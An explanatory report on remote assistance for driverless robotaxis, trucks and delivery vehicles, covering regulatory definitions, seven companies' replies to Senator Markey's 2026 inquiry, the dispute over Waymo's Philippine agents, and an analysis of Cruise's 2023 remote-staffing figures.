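# Remote assistance for driverless robotaxis and delivery vehicles

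## What remote assistance is and which fleets use it

Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle while the vehicle drives itself. Companies that run driverless taxis, trucks and delivery vehicles employ people in remote centres to do this. A vehicle sends a request when it meets a situation its software cannot resolve, and a person in the centre answers a question, approves a manoeuvre or suggests a path. California's regulations call this person a remote assistant, and companies also use the terms agent, specialist and tactician.

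The usual example is a confusing construction zone. The newsletter Changing Lanes describes one where traffic cones narrow two lanes to one, but some cones are out of line and others have fallen over, so it is unclear which lane is closed. A driverless car that cannot tell from its sensor data can stop before the cones and ask a remote centre for help. A person there looks at the scene and replies that the right lane is open. The car's software uses the reply to plan a path through, and the car drives on. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the US robotaxi market, compares the exchange to phoning a friend in its blog post *Fleet response* (2024).

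### The driving system and its limits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. The definitions in its *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* rely on J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International that grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5.

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. The driving task, which regulations call the dynamic driving task, is the real-time work of steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road, responding to what is on it, choosing manoeuvres and signalling to others. It excludes strategic choices such as the destination and departure time, so a dispatcher who sends an empty car to a different address is not performing the driving task.

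The operational design domain is the set of places, hours, weather conditions and road types for which engineers designed the system. A domain might include city streets at night but exclude snow.

A minimal risk condition is a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle reaches it through a fallback, the regulations' term for the response to a serious malfunction or to leaving the operational design domain. California's definition does not specify where the vehicle must stop, so a car stopped in a traffic lane can meet it. A car that pauses at traffic cones while it waits for remote assistance has not given up its trip, and its pause is not necessarily a minimal risk condition.

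At Level 4, the most important level for robotaxis, the system does the whole driving task inside its domain and brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition by itself. No one has to be ready to take over.

### Four jobs in the remote centre

Press reports tend to call everyone in a remote centre a "remote operator". The label covers people who do quite different work.

Remote assistance in the strict sense is occasional. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) quotes J3016, which defines it as the "event-driven" provision of "information or advice" to a vehicle in driverless operation, so that the trip can continue when the driving system meets a situation it cannot manage. California's definition also allows a remote assistant to give the vehicle revised goals or tasks, and to alert the driving system that it needs to fall back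 to a minimal risk condition, which can end the trip.

In remote driving, a person outside the driver's seat performs part or all of the driving task or the fallback in real time. SAE J3016 and the California rules both list braking, steering, acceleration and gear changes. Under the SAE definition, a remote driver may even sit inside the vehicle, as long as that person is not in the driver's seat and does not use the built-in controls.

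Pressing a remote stop button is hard to classify as either assistance or driving, because it brakes the vehicle but does not otherwise control it. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) puts it in a separate category, remote intervention, along with releasing a halted vehicle and sounding its horn. In California, remote assistants must be able to immobilise a vehicle, and this ability does not make them remote drivers, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a legislative hearing.

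Continuous monitoring means watching a vehicle or a fleet whether or not any vehicle has requested help. Wolf and colleagues divide it between a remote operator, who watches one vehicle, and a fleet manager, who looks for abnormalities across many. They cite an earlier argument that one person cannot support a single vehicle and oversee a fleet at the same time, because understanding what is happening in either case takes too much attention. The need for constant watching affects cost, because a person who must do it can cover far fewer vehicles than one who answers requests in turn.

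Rider and emergency support staff mostly talk to people, such as a passenger worried about a delay, a police officer, or a fire crew that needs a car moved. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a Waymo car picking up a passenger near a mass shooting in Austin blocked an ambulance. Since 1 July 2026, California has required a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials, which staff who know the vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds.

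Official and company terms can each cover several of these jobs. California's term "remote operations support" includes assistance, remote driving, customer support and dispatching. Waymo also uses "remote assistance" broadly. The figure of about 70 agents on duty worldwide in its *Advice, not control* (2026) includes the Event Response Team, a US-based group that coordinates with emergency responders and manages what happens after a collision. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that members of this team are also the only Waymo staff who can move a stopped vehicle. A headcount under either term can therefore be compared with another company's only after checking which jobs it includes.

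### A different test from Germany

SAE and California classify remote workers by what the person does, while Shi and colleagues, a mostly German group from research institutes, universities and industry, classify them by what the vehicle does with the person's input. They divide a driving system into three stages. "Sense" turns sensor data into a model of the surroundings and predicts where other road users will go. "Plan" picks a behaviour, such as waiting or overtaking, and sets a path and speed. "Act" carries out that plan using the steering, throttle and brakes. They count the person as assisting if the vehicle processes the input only at Sense or Plan, and as driving if the input goes to the controllers or actuators at Act.

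For the cones, both approaches give the same result, because "the right lane is open" feeds Sense or Plan and the software still controls the wheels. The results can differ when the remote person has driving equipment. Shi and colleagues imagine a car that has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, and a person at a desk who uses a steering wheel and pedals to steer straight over it. If the car's software treats those movements only as evidence that the object is harmless, and then drives on by its own plan, the person has given remote assistance. An inspector would have to examine the vehicle's software to know this, since a visit to the control room would not reveal it. The German test is therefore more exact but harder for an outsider to apply. For example, the Waymo response team's power to move a stopped car could count as remote assistance or not, depending on which stage receives the command.

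The group also does not treat monitoring as a separate form of remote operation. They argue that watching must have a purpose, so it belongs to whichever task it serves. This is persuasive as an account of how information flows, but a company scheduling staff still has to know whether it is paying people to watch or to wait for requests.

German law has a role that fits this definition of a remote assistant. Amendments to the Road Traffic Act in 2021 created the "technical supervisor", who can approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes or suggest another. The vehicle must check the suggestion and may refuse one that would endanger someone. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously. Remote driving on German public roads became lawful only in December 2025, under an ordinance that runs for five years.

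### Why a Level 4 vehicle still asks

A Level 4 vehicle can drive and bring itself to a safe stop without a human driver, but the rating does not require it to finish every trip. A car stopped at traffic cones could wait indefinitely or abandon its journey and still meet the rating. Remote assistants are there largely to help the passengers and the drivers stuck behind the car.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the US senator who opened an inquiry into remote assistance in February 2026, wrote in its report that the practice raises questions about "the true level of autonomy" that companies have achieved. The companies have the stronger case under the formal definition, because J3016 provides for remote assistance to driverless vehicles. But their defence depends on the vehicle being able to check the advice it receives, and sometimes it cannot. Shi and colleagues describe an assistant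 who tells a car that an area is drivable although the car has detected an object there. The car may then disregard the object, which weakens its collision avoidance and makes safety depend partly on the assistant's judgement, whatever the vehicle's rating. Shi and colleagues hold that the assistant must keep watching in such a case, because the input has taken the vehicle outside its operational design domain.

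The line between the situations a vehicle handles alone and those in which it requests help can be called its autonomy boundary. This is different from the edge of the operational design domain. Engineers set the domain in advance, in terms such as streets, hours and weather, and California has required companies to submit it since 2018. The autonomy boundary becomes apparent in traffic. For example, a car may pass a tidy construction zone unaided but request help at an untidy one on the same street, on the same dry afternoon, even though both are inside the domain. Wolf and colleagues allow for this kind of help inside the domain, and also for help that briefly extends it, as when an assistant lets a car cross a solid line to get around an obstruction.

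The boundary can also move while the domain stays the same. After a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo updated its cars to handle unlit traffic signals better, a change that would not appear on a map of the service area.

Remote assistance depends on the driving system noticing that it is in difficulty. In 2026 a car belonging to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, drove into an emergency scene thick with smoke, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A Zoox employee then guided it remotely as it reversed out, according to the federal recall report described in Maxwell (2026), *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco*. The fault was in software that could fail to detect heavy smoke, and the remote guidance came too late to keep the car out of the scene.

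How often vehicles need remote assistance became a public question in 2023, when figures about the robotaxi company Cruise came out. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey's inquiry disclosed how often its assistants step in. California now asks manufacturers for a broad summary of what triggers a request for assistance.

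### The fleets in late 2026

Waymo is the largest US operator. It had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). A June recall of nearly 3,900 of its robotaxis supports the first figure. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reported a target of 8,000 for the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in little more than two months. By October, Waymo was operating in 15 US metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026).

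Counts of Tesla's robotaxi fleet differ. Texas had 1,507 driverless Teslas and 1,321 Waymo vehicles registered in mid-November, according to 凤凰网's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal. Slightly more than half of the Teslas were Cybercabs, two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals. Some registered cars may not yet have begun to carry passengers. Robotaxi Tracker, a website that combines public records with sightings from volunteers, put Tesla's whole robotaxi fleet at more than 1,300 in early December, a figure Kothari cites in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. It is unclear how many of the ten million miles in that title Tesla drove under supervision.

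Requests for help come from cars on the road, so mileage is a better guide to a remote centre's workload than the number of registered vehicles. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, found that Waymo was driving about seven times as many miles a week as Tesla's robotaxis in October.

About a million people had ridden in Zoox's vehicles by December, and the vehicles had driven more than three million miles across four US markets by mid-November, according to The Las Vegas Focal's *Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service to Downtown Las Vegas and Arts District* (2026). In San Francisco, its wider service was still open only to people admitted from a waiting list. Zoox's cars have no driver's seat, so a worker who reaches a stranded one cannot just get in and drive it.

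The other companies Markey questioned are May Mobility and Motional, which carry passengers; Aurora, which develops driverless trucks; and Nuro, which started with small delivery vehicles and has since moved into robotaxis. In the autumn of 2026, Nuro, Uber and the carmaker Lucid began testing cars with nobody at the wheel on public roads south of San Francisco. California's April rules opened the state to driverless truck companies by ending its ban on driverless vehicles above 10,000 pounds.

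The large robotaxi operators in China are Baidu (through its Apollo Go service), Pony.ai and WeRide. Pony.ai once tested in California, where the DMV twice withdrew its permission, and later shifted its operations to China. Starship Technologies, Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics run delivery robots on pavements, where a robot that stops to wait for help obstructs pedestrians and wheelchair users rather than traffic.

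Cruise no longer runs a robotaxi service. The DMV revoked its driverless permits after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding it. General Motors still uses Cruise's technology in Super Cruise, a driver-assistance system for private cars.

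## How a request for help runs, by the companies' own accounts

Most of what outsiders know about a help session, the exchange that begins when a vehicle requests remote assistance, comes from the companies. Waymo described its process in its 2024 blog post. On 3 February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven companies what their remote assistants may do, whether any of them drive vehicles from a distance, where they work, what licences they hold and what happens when the connection fails (Markey, 2026). The senator's office published the seven replies in one file, including *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from the truck company Aurora. Aurora, May Mobility, Tesla and Waymo went through the questions roughly in order, while Motional, Nuro and Zoox wrote general letters that leave more questions unanswered.

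### One session from start to finish

A session usually begins when the vehicle's software encounters something ambiguous and sends a request. Motional gives the example of an unusual traffic control at a pickup area, and Aurora gives that of an unusual road closure. According to Waymo's letter, its cars also send requests when the software could confidently carry on alone, because extra context adds a margin of safety. Some requests have little to do with driving. Waymo's agents check whether a car is occupied or needs cleaning, and they confirm whether a collision has taken place. In a Tesla, the passenger can also ask for help, and the operator then talks to them over an audio link.

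The request then goes to a person. Waymo's system matches it with an available agent certified for that type of request, who returns to a general pool afterwards. Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests, but they cannot connect to a car whenever they like because internal software assigns the connections. Zoox tracks how busy its assistants are across several centres. If they are too busy, it can bring in more staff, move sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to the public.

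Waymo says explicitly that its agents do not watch cars between requests for help. Zoox and Nuro are less clear. In its letter, Zoox says its remote team monitors the fleet, but its "tacticians" do not get involved until a car sends a request. Nuro refers to remote assistants who "supervise" vehicles. Neither company explains how much watching this involves.

While the vehicle waits for an answer, it may be moving or stopped. Motional's car normally makes a controlled stop before it sends the request, and most of its sessions take place at a standstill or at very low speed. Waymo's software keeps driving and making decisions with the information it has. The scene can change during those seconds and make the request unnecessary, for example when a truck that was blocking the lane drives away. Waymo told Markey that its software resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers,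 but gave no percentage. Continuing to drive keeps traffic flowing, but the answer can be out of date when it arrives. Stopping mostly avoids that problem but may block the lane.

Because the assistant joins partway through an event, the companies send more than a single picture. Waymo gives its agents live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional view of what the car's sensors have detected. The agents can also rewind the video, which would help if a road worker had waved the car forward just before the session opened. Zoox's tool adds sound and shows the software's planned action. Motional's agents receive the car's proposed plan and a view outside, but they have no access to cabin cameras or microphones. Waymo's occupancy and cleanliness checks suggest that some of its agents can see inside the car, although its letter does not describe that view. Markey had asked about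 passengers' privacy for this reason.

Agents' answers range from plain facts to something close to instructions. In the case of the misplaced traffic cones, a Waymo agent only has to say which lane is closed. An agent can also request that the car use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, draw a path for it to consider. Waymo gives the example of a narrow street where its car and a truck block each other. The car does not normally drive over private driveways, but the agent's guidance helps it make room for the truck to pass.

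Motional's agents usually approve the car's own plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a congested drop-off area. Tesla's operators can change the destination or a point along the route, while the software continues to drive the car.

Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the agent's thinking time. If the car then proceeds, the session ends.

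### When nobody answers

Aurora has the clearest rule for an unanswered request. If an assistant does not respond, for whatever reason, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. The rule matters more for a truck at freeway speed than for a taxi in a side street, because a truck that stopped in its lane would be a serious hazard.

Most of the other letters cover the narrower problem of a lost connection. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over. Motional's car moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and stops. Nuro's vehicle comes to a "safe state", which the company does not define, and Zoox's can pull over without any contact with the remote centre. None of these accounts describes what happens when the connection works but every assistant is busy. To prevent a queue, Waymo can reassign work from one centre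 to another and Zoox can put fewer cars on the road, but neither account gives the time a car would wait at the cones if a queue formed.

May Mobility does not say what its vehicle does if a request goes unanswered. Its system blocks expired commands, so an approval that arrives too late should have no effect. Tesla does not describe a general fallback either.

If a remote session fails to get a vehicle moving, Waymo sends its roadside team to retrieve it, and Motional may send nearby field staff. The report on the inquiry, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), points out a weakness in the whole arrangement, which relies on the vehicle being able to get off the road without the guidance it has just requested. A car with cones on one side and traffic on the other may be unable to do that.

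### How the vehicle checks an answer

The companies' main safety argument is that the vehicle does not have to follow the assistant's guidance. May Mobility's driving system must validate every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. Motional's system checks the surroundings again at the moment of the manoeuvre and will not proceed if it detects an object in the path. Nuro designed its system to override an input that could create a safety risk. Aurora's truck acts on a suggestion only when it can find a safe way to do so. Zoox's robotaxi would not follow guidance that conflicts with what is now in front of it, even if a delay meant the assistant was looking at an old image.

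Waymo supports the claim with a video. An agent has suggested a route, but the car detects a cyclist about to enter it and waits. Once the way is clear, the car backs up to make space, the agent proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does. Waymo also told Markey that it tests the car's ability to refuse unsafe paths in every software release.

Markey's office concluded that all seven companies had given this assurance, but Tesla's published letter does not state it explicitly. In the letter, Tesla says that its system restricts speed and acceleration, and that it checks the quality of the connection and confirms that the car is in working order before accepting any command. Tesla does not claim there that the car will judge whether the operator is right, though it may have said more to the senator's staff in private.

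The examples from Motional and Waymo both involve a physical obstacle, which is the easiest thing for a car to check because its sensors can detect a cyclist whatever the agent has said. But many requests are about meaning, such as which lane a row of cones is supposed to close or whether a signal applies to the car. Changing Lanes, which defends Waymo, describes software that compares the advice with its own perception and, if the two don't match, requests help again or rejects the advice. However, the car requested help because its own perception had not settled the question, and it would seldom need to do so if it could reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one.

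The check should therefore catch a wrong answer that would send the car into an obstacle, but it may miss one that sends the car down an empty lane. Markey's office doubts the assurance because of a case of the second kind. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information. Waymo's letter assigns braking and evasive action entirely to the car, and the company does not present remote assistance as a defence against collisions. This division is sensible, but it leaves the assistant's answer with more influence over whether the car obeys traffic law than the word "advice" suggests.

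### Seven designs compared

The table draws on the companies' letters and on latency figures that May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox later gave Markey's staff. Latency here is the delay in sending data between the vehicle and the remote centre, not including the time a person takes to respond.

| Company | What a remote assistant may do | Where assistants work | Licence rule | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
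| Aurora | Give information or advice | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania | US licence, with five years of driving history and a clean record | No figure |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | Ann Arbor, Michigan | US licence | 100–140 ms one way; worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan, suggest another path, or direct the car to move or stop | Las Vegas, Nevada | US licence, except for a few staff whose disability prevents them from getting one | 300 ms from car to assistant; 80 ms back |
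| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | United States | US licence and clean record | 200 ms one way |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path or destination, nudge the car forwards or backwards, lock doors, reboot systems; as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Austin, Texas; Palo Alto, California | US licence for at least three years and clean record | No figure |
| Waymo | Answer questions, request a lane, propose a path; the US event team can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Local licence (US or Philippine) and clean record | Median one way: 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
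| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Several US centres | Valid licence | Worst case 333 ms |

Tesla's design differs from the others in allowing remote driving. An operator may take direct control only after every other option has failed, only at 2 mph or less, and only if the car's software grants access. The car can then travel at no more than 10 mph. (Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla states that direct control can begin only from a standstill, which is slightly stricter.) Tesla says remote driving lets a car in a bad position move promptly, without waiting for a police officer or a field worker. But delayed video is a bigger problem for a remote driver than for an adviser. Tesla gave Markey no latency figure, but at 10 mph a car travels about 1.3 metres during a delay of 300 milliseconds.

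Waymo says no one can drive its cars remotely, and it told Markey that it has never used remote driving. But it has built a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a high-speed road from the adjacent lane. A specially trained member of the US event team can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. Waymo has used the tool only in training. Waymo did not explain in its letter how the software handles the command in enough detail to settle whether this is assistance or driving.

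Waymo says its remote tool is for moving a vehicle to the shoulder of a fast road, a much narrower purpose than some press coverage suggested. *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, in the Malaysian newspaper The Star (2026), described a general ability to move a stopped vehicle. By Waymo's description, the company could not count on the tool to clear a blocked city street. In Austin, a police officer got into a Waymo car that was blocking an ambulance and drove it out of the way, Axios reported.

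May Mobility's assistants never touch the controls, but they can widen what the vehicle may do. The vehicle proposes a choice outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, and the assistant approves it or suggests something else. At the cones, the assistant might permit the vehicle to cross a line that it normally treats as a barrier. May Mobility does not say whether its assistants watch until the manoeuvre is complete, as Shi and colleagues would require if the assistant's input took the vehicle outside its operational design domain.

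The work Motional describes in its letter, approving plans and suggesting paths, is remote assistance under the usual definition, although the company denies using "Remote Assistance Operators" and calls its service Remote Vehicle Assistance. Markey's office noted that Motional's cars typically ran with a person on board at the time, so someone could step in if a remote session went wrong. Motional also reports that what its cars request help with has changed greatly since 2022.

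Little is public about how Nuro and Zoox handle requests for help. Nuro declined to give specifics, saying they could expose security weaknesses or confidential information. Zoox operates under an exemption granted by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. The exemption expressly permits Zoox's remote guidance, subject to training and reporting requirements.

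The companies also set different work schedules for their assistants. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between three and four days a week. May Mobility's shift lasts seven and three-quarter hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla allows no more than five days in a row and about seven and a half hours of active work a day. Waymo's agents can log out whenever they are tired, and the system passes their tasks to someone else. Waymo also suspends an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, until the agent has retrained. None of the letters includes evidence that the company's schedule keeps errors low.

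The latency figures are hard to compare because Waymo reports a median, May Mobility a usual range, and Zoox only a worst case. Motional's delay is nearly four times longer from car to assistant than from assistant to car, probably because the car sends video and the assistant sends back a small message. Markey had asked for two more useful figures, the time from a vehicle's request until a person begins to deal with it and the time from the person's input until the vehicle acts. Most of the companies that gave figures reported transmission delay instead. Waymo's "matter of seconds" is the only public estimate of the full wait, and it is an average with no worst case given.

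### The dispute over staff in the Philippines

On 4 February 2026, the day after Markey sent his letters, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that some of the company's remote staff work in the Philippines. SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) quotes him as saying, "They provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles." Markey called the practice a safety issue. Waymo later confirmed that about half of its agents are in the Philippines. None of the other six companies uses overseas assistants.

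Senator Markey argued that a greater distance can slow the connection, so an agent may give advice on a scene that has already changed. He also warned that hostile actors could seize a foreign centre and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles, and that foreign laws on data and cybersecurity may be weaker than American ones. He noted, too, that a person without a US driving licence has not had to pass a test on US road rules. Carter (2026), a Republican congressman writing to the transportation secretary, added that overseas staff might not understand English or American road signs and would be beyond the reach of US courts. The one crash in Carter's letter involved a commercial driver on a California freeway, so it is not evidence about remote assistants.

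Waymo replied that latency depends much more on network routes than on distance. Its two US operations are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. It also argued that a delay that would be dangerous in remote driving is tolerable in remote advice, because the car keeps checking the advice against current conditions. Philippine agents must hold a local licence, have a clean driving record, pass drug tests and reach an upper-intermediate level of English. They train on US road rules and retrain every six months. Outside contractors and Waymo managers supervise them, and the event team in the United States handles the most complex tasks.

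Markey's office answered that, by Waymo's own figures, the delay is two-thirds longer from abroad (250 milliseconds) than from US centres (150 milliseconds). That difference is a poor reason to object to overseas assistance. At 30 mph, a car covers about 1.3 metres in the extra 100 milliseconds, while the whole exchange takes seconds. Signals from Motional's cars take 300 milliseconds to reach a centre in Las Vegas, longer than Waymo's take to reach the Philippines. The research Markey cites for danger at 300 milliseconds concerns remote driving, and he acknowledges in his report that no study or federal standard has identified a dangerous length of delay for remote assistance.

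The takeover argument also depends on what the centre can do. If Waymo's description is accurate, a hostile group in a Philippine centre could not steer the cars or use the 2 mph tool. It could still give false answers or none, which might leave many cars stopped in traffic. A group inside a US centre could do the same, so the case for moving the work to the US depends on whether American sites are easier to protect and investigate.

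The objection about road rules is stronger. An agent interpreting a road sign or a school bus's signals needs to know what they mean in that state. Training can teach this, and a US licence is weak proof of it, since a person may have passed the test decades ago. But Waymo described its training without giving results. Comparing error rates between its US and Philippine agents on the same type of request would do much to resolve this, but neither Waymo nor Markey's office has published such a comparison.

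The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced on 31 March that he had asked NHTSA to investigate and was preparing a bill on the location, latency and qualifications of remote assistants. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes a transport bill that a House committee advanced by 62 votes to 2 in May, though despite its title the article does not report a vote by the full House. For driverless commercial vehicles, the bill would require remote drivers, dispatchers and any remote assistants who perform specified parts of the driving task to be in the United States.

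An earlier version of California State Senator Dave Cortese's bill, SB 1246, would have required remote assistants as well as remote drivers to work in the United States and hold California licences, according to his office. The summary his office released when the bill went to the governor, *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, applies the location rule to remote drivers and says a US licence is required. A rule in that form would not affect Waymo's staff in the Philippines as long as they only advised the vehicles and did not drive them.

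### What a company's own description can establish

The letters are good evidence of what the companies intended to build. They give several specifics that an inspector could check, such as Tesla's 10 mph limit or the location of Waymo's event team. They also include details unfavourable to the companies. Markey had written in his letters that remote assistants do not directly control a vehicle's steering, braking or acceleration, and Tesla corrected him by disclosing that its operators sometimes may.

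The companies' accounts are much weaker evidence of how often the designs work. Markey asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional replied that it had none. Aurora and May Mobility answered mainly that their assistants do not control the vehicle. That does not address the question, because bad advice can contribute to a crash even when no one is driving remotely. May Mobility and Waymo treated the details as confidential business information, and Tesla left the question out of its reply. No company reported how often its vehicles reject advice, how often assistants are wrong, or how many unanswered requests end with a vehicle stopped in a lane.

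Of the seven companies, only Waymo cites an outside audit of its remote assistance. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's centres, reviewed training and daily operations, and examined whether the work met the definition of remote assistance. It confirmed that Waymo followed a 2023 industry best-practice document whose development Aurora had led. The audit supports the claim that Waymo's agents advise and do not drive, but it did not measure how good their advice is.

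Markey's letter cites a 2021 news report in which an anonymous former Waymo remote operator recalled having to "disengage" the driving system about 30 times a day. Waymo had publicly reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. Markey called the gap unexplained. The worker and the company may have used the same word for different events, so the two figures may not be comparable.

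The companies could calculate many of the missing rates from records they already keep. All seven told Markey that they log their remote sessions. May Mobility adds each assistant's proposal to the vehicle's log, and Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing.

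## Cruise in 2023: the leaked figures and the company's reply

Two figures about Cruise's remote staff made remote assistance a public issue. They appeared about halfway through a New York Times article of 3 November 2023 on the company's wider troubles. Cruise had halted its driverless cars the month before, after one of them dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2024) was among the first to notice the figures, and he reprinted the passage in his yearly review of technology predictions.

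The Times reported that a "vast operations staff" supported Cruise's 400 cars, half of which were in San Francisco. It put the staff at 1.5 workers per vehicle and said they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. The newspaper attributed the intervention figure to two people familiar with Cruise's operations, but cited no source in that passage for the staffing ratio. It also reported that workers often had to do something "to remotely control a car" after receiving a signal that it was having problems.

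Cruise accepted most of the leaked figures but disputed that each driverless taxi had one and a half remote drivers, which a reader could easily conclude from them.

### What Cruise said

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, responded within days in a comment on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. He wrote that the cars were receiving remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time on average, "in complex urban environments". According to Vogt, the distance reported in the Times reflected how often a car opened a help session. Cars resolved many of these sessions themselves before a person looked, he wrote, because the software often requested help before it was certain to need it. Many other sessions took seconds and confirmed that the car could proceed. Some took longer and involved guiding the car through a tricky situation.

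Vogt wrote that Cruise kept more assistants than its small fleet needed, so it could handle local bursts of requests. A larger fleet would need fewer assistants per car. He also believed that the Times had counted people who clean, charge and maintain the cars.

The company then sent CNBC a statement, which Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* quotes. Spokesperson Tiffany Testo repeated the 2 to 4% figure and said that a session typically occurred every 4 to 5 miles, with one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Common triggers were blocked paths, such as at construction sites, and objects the software could not identify. The assistant gave the car "wayfinding intel" but did not control it. New assistants passed background and driving-record checks, then trained for two weeks, partly by shadowing live work.

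Teslarati's *Cruise CEO explains robotaxi fleet's human remote assistance system* treats Cruise's figure of one session every 4 to 5 miles as a correction of the Times. The correction is small, because Cruise's range falls within the newspaper's and leaves out only the higher frequencies, up to one session every 2.5 miles. The Times's sources may have been describing the busiest districts or hours while Cruise gave an average, but neither side explained the difference.

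### Workers, assistants and sessions

The numbers in the dispute measure different things, and several of them sound alike.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 workers per vehicle | New York Times | Operations staff; by Vogt's account, including people who clean, charge and maintain cars |
| One assistant per 15–20 cars | Cruise's spokesperson | Remote assistants only, apparently those on duty |
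| Every 2.5–5 miles | New York Times, from two insiders | "Interventions" in the article; sessions opened by cars, according to Vogt |
| Every 4–5 miles | Cruise's spokesperson | Sessions, whether or not a person ends up answering |
| 2–4% of the time | Vogt and the spokesperson | Share of driverless time during which a session is open |

The two staffing figures differ by a factor of 22 to 30, and shifts explain part of the gap. Staffing one post day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sickness. With all 400 cars on the road at once, Cruise would have needed 20 to 27 assistants on duty, and so about 85 to 110 employees in that job. The Times's ratio gives 600 workers for the same fleet, which leaves roughly 500 people in other jobs.

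That figure seems high for cleaning and charging alone, but the category was broad. Cruise also had field teams to retrieve stranded cars, and a job advertisement from Cruise in Phoenix describes another remote role, the "Incident Expert", who handled collisions and police requests. Only contingent workers who had already spent more than 180 days in that role or as remote assistance advisors could apply. At least some of the assistants were therefore not regular employees, so a count of Cruise's own employees would have missed them.

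The number of workers per car also depends on which cars are counted. Brooks gives Cruise's fleet at the end of 2023 as 950 vehicles, more than twice the Times's figure of 400. With 950 cars, the same 600 workers come to about 0.6 per car.

Such calculations cannot show how often a person actually answered. The Times wrote that workers "intervened", while Vogt wrote that cars opened sessions and that "many" closed without a human, but he did not give the share. A person would have answered every 8 to 10 miles if half the sessions had closed that way, or about every 5 miles if a tenth had.

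### Whether the figures fit together

Readers can check Cruise's numbers against each other. The average session length equals the share of time in sessions times the miles between sessions, divided by the car's average speed. Cruise's statements did not include a speed, but ten miles an hour is a reasonable guess for a city car whose average includes time at traffic lights.

At 10 mph, a car takes 24 to 30 minutes to cover 4 to 5 miles. Two per cent of 24 minutes is 29 seconds, and 4% of 30 minutes is 72 seconds, so the average session would have lasted somewhere between about 30 and 70 seconds. A faster car gives shorter sessions:

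| Assumed average speed | Time between sessions | Session length if assisted 2% of the time | Session length if assisted 4% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 24–30 minutes | 29–36 seconds | 58–72 seconds |
| 15 mph | 16–20 minutes | 19–24 seconds | 38–48 seconds |
| 35 mph | 7–9 minutes | 8–10 seconds | 16–21 seconds |

The last row is a limit rather than an estimate, because no city fleet averages its top speed. In December 2022, Cruise (2022) asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger services, to let it operate at up to 35 mph. At 10 mph, the Times's shortest distance, 2.5 miles, gives sessions of 18 to 36 seconds.

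All of these lengths are compatible with Vogt's description of many sessions that took seconds and some that took longer. However, an average of under a minute can still include frequent waits long enough to annoy other drivers. For example, if four sessions in five lasted 10 seconds and the overall average was 50 seconds, the remaining fifth would have averaged three and a half minutes, and each car would have had one of those every 20 to 25 miles.

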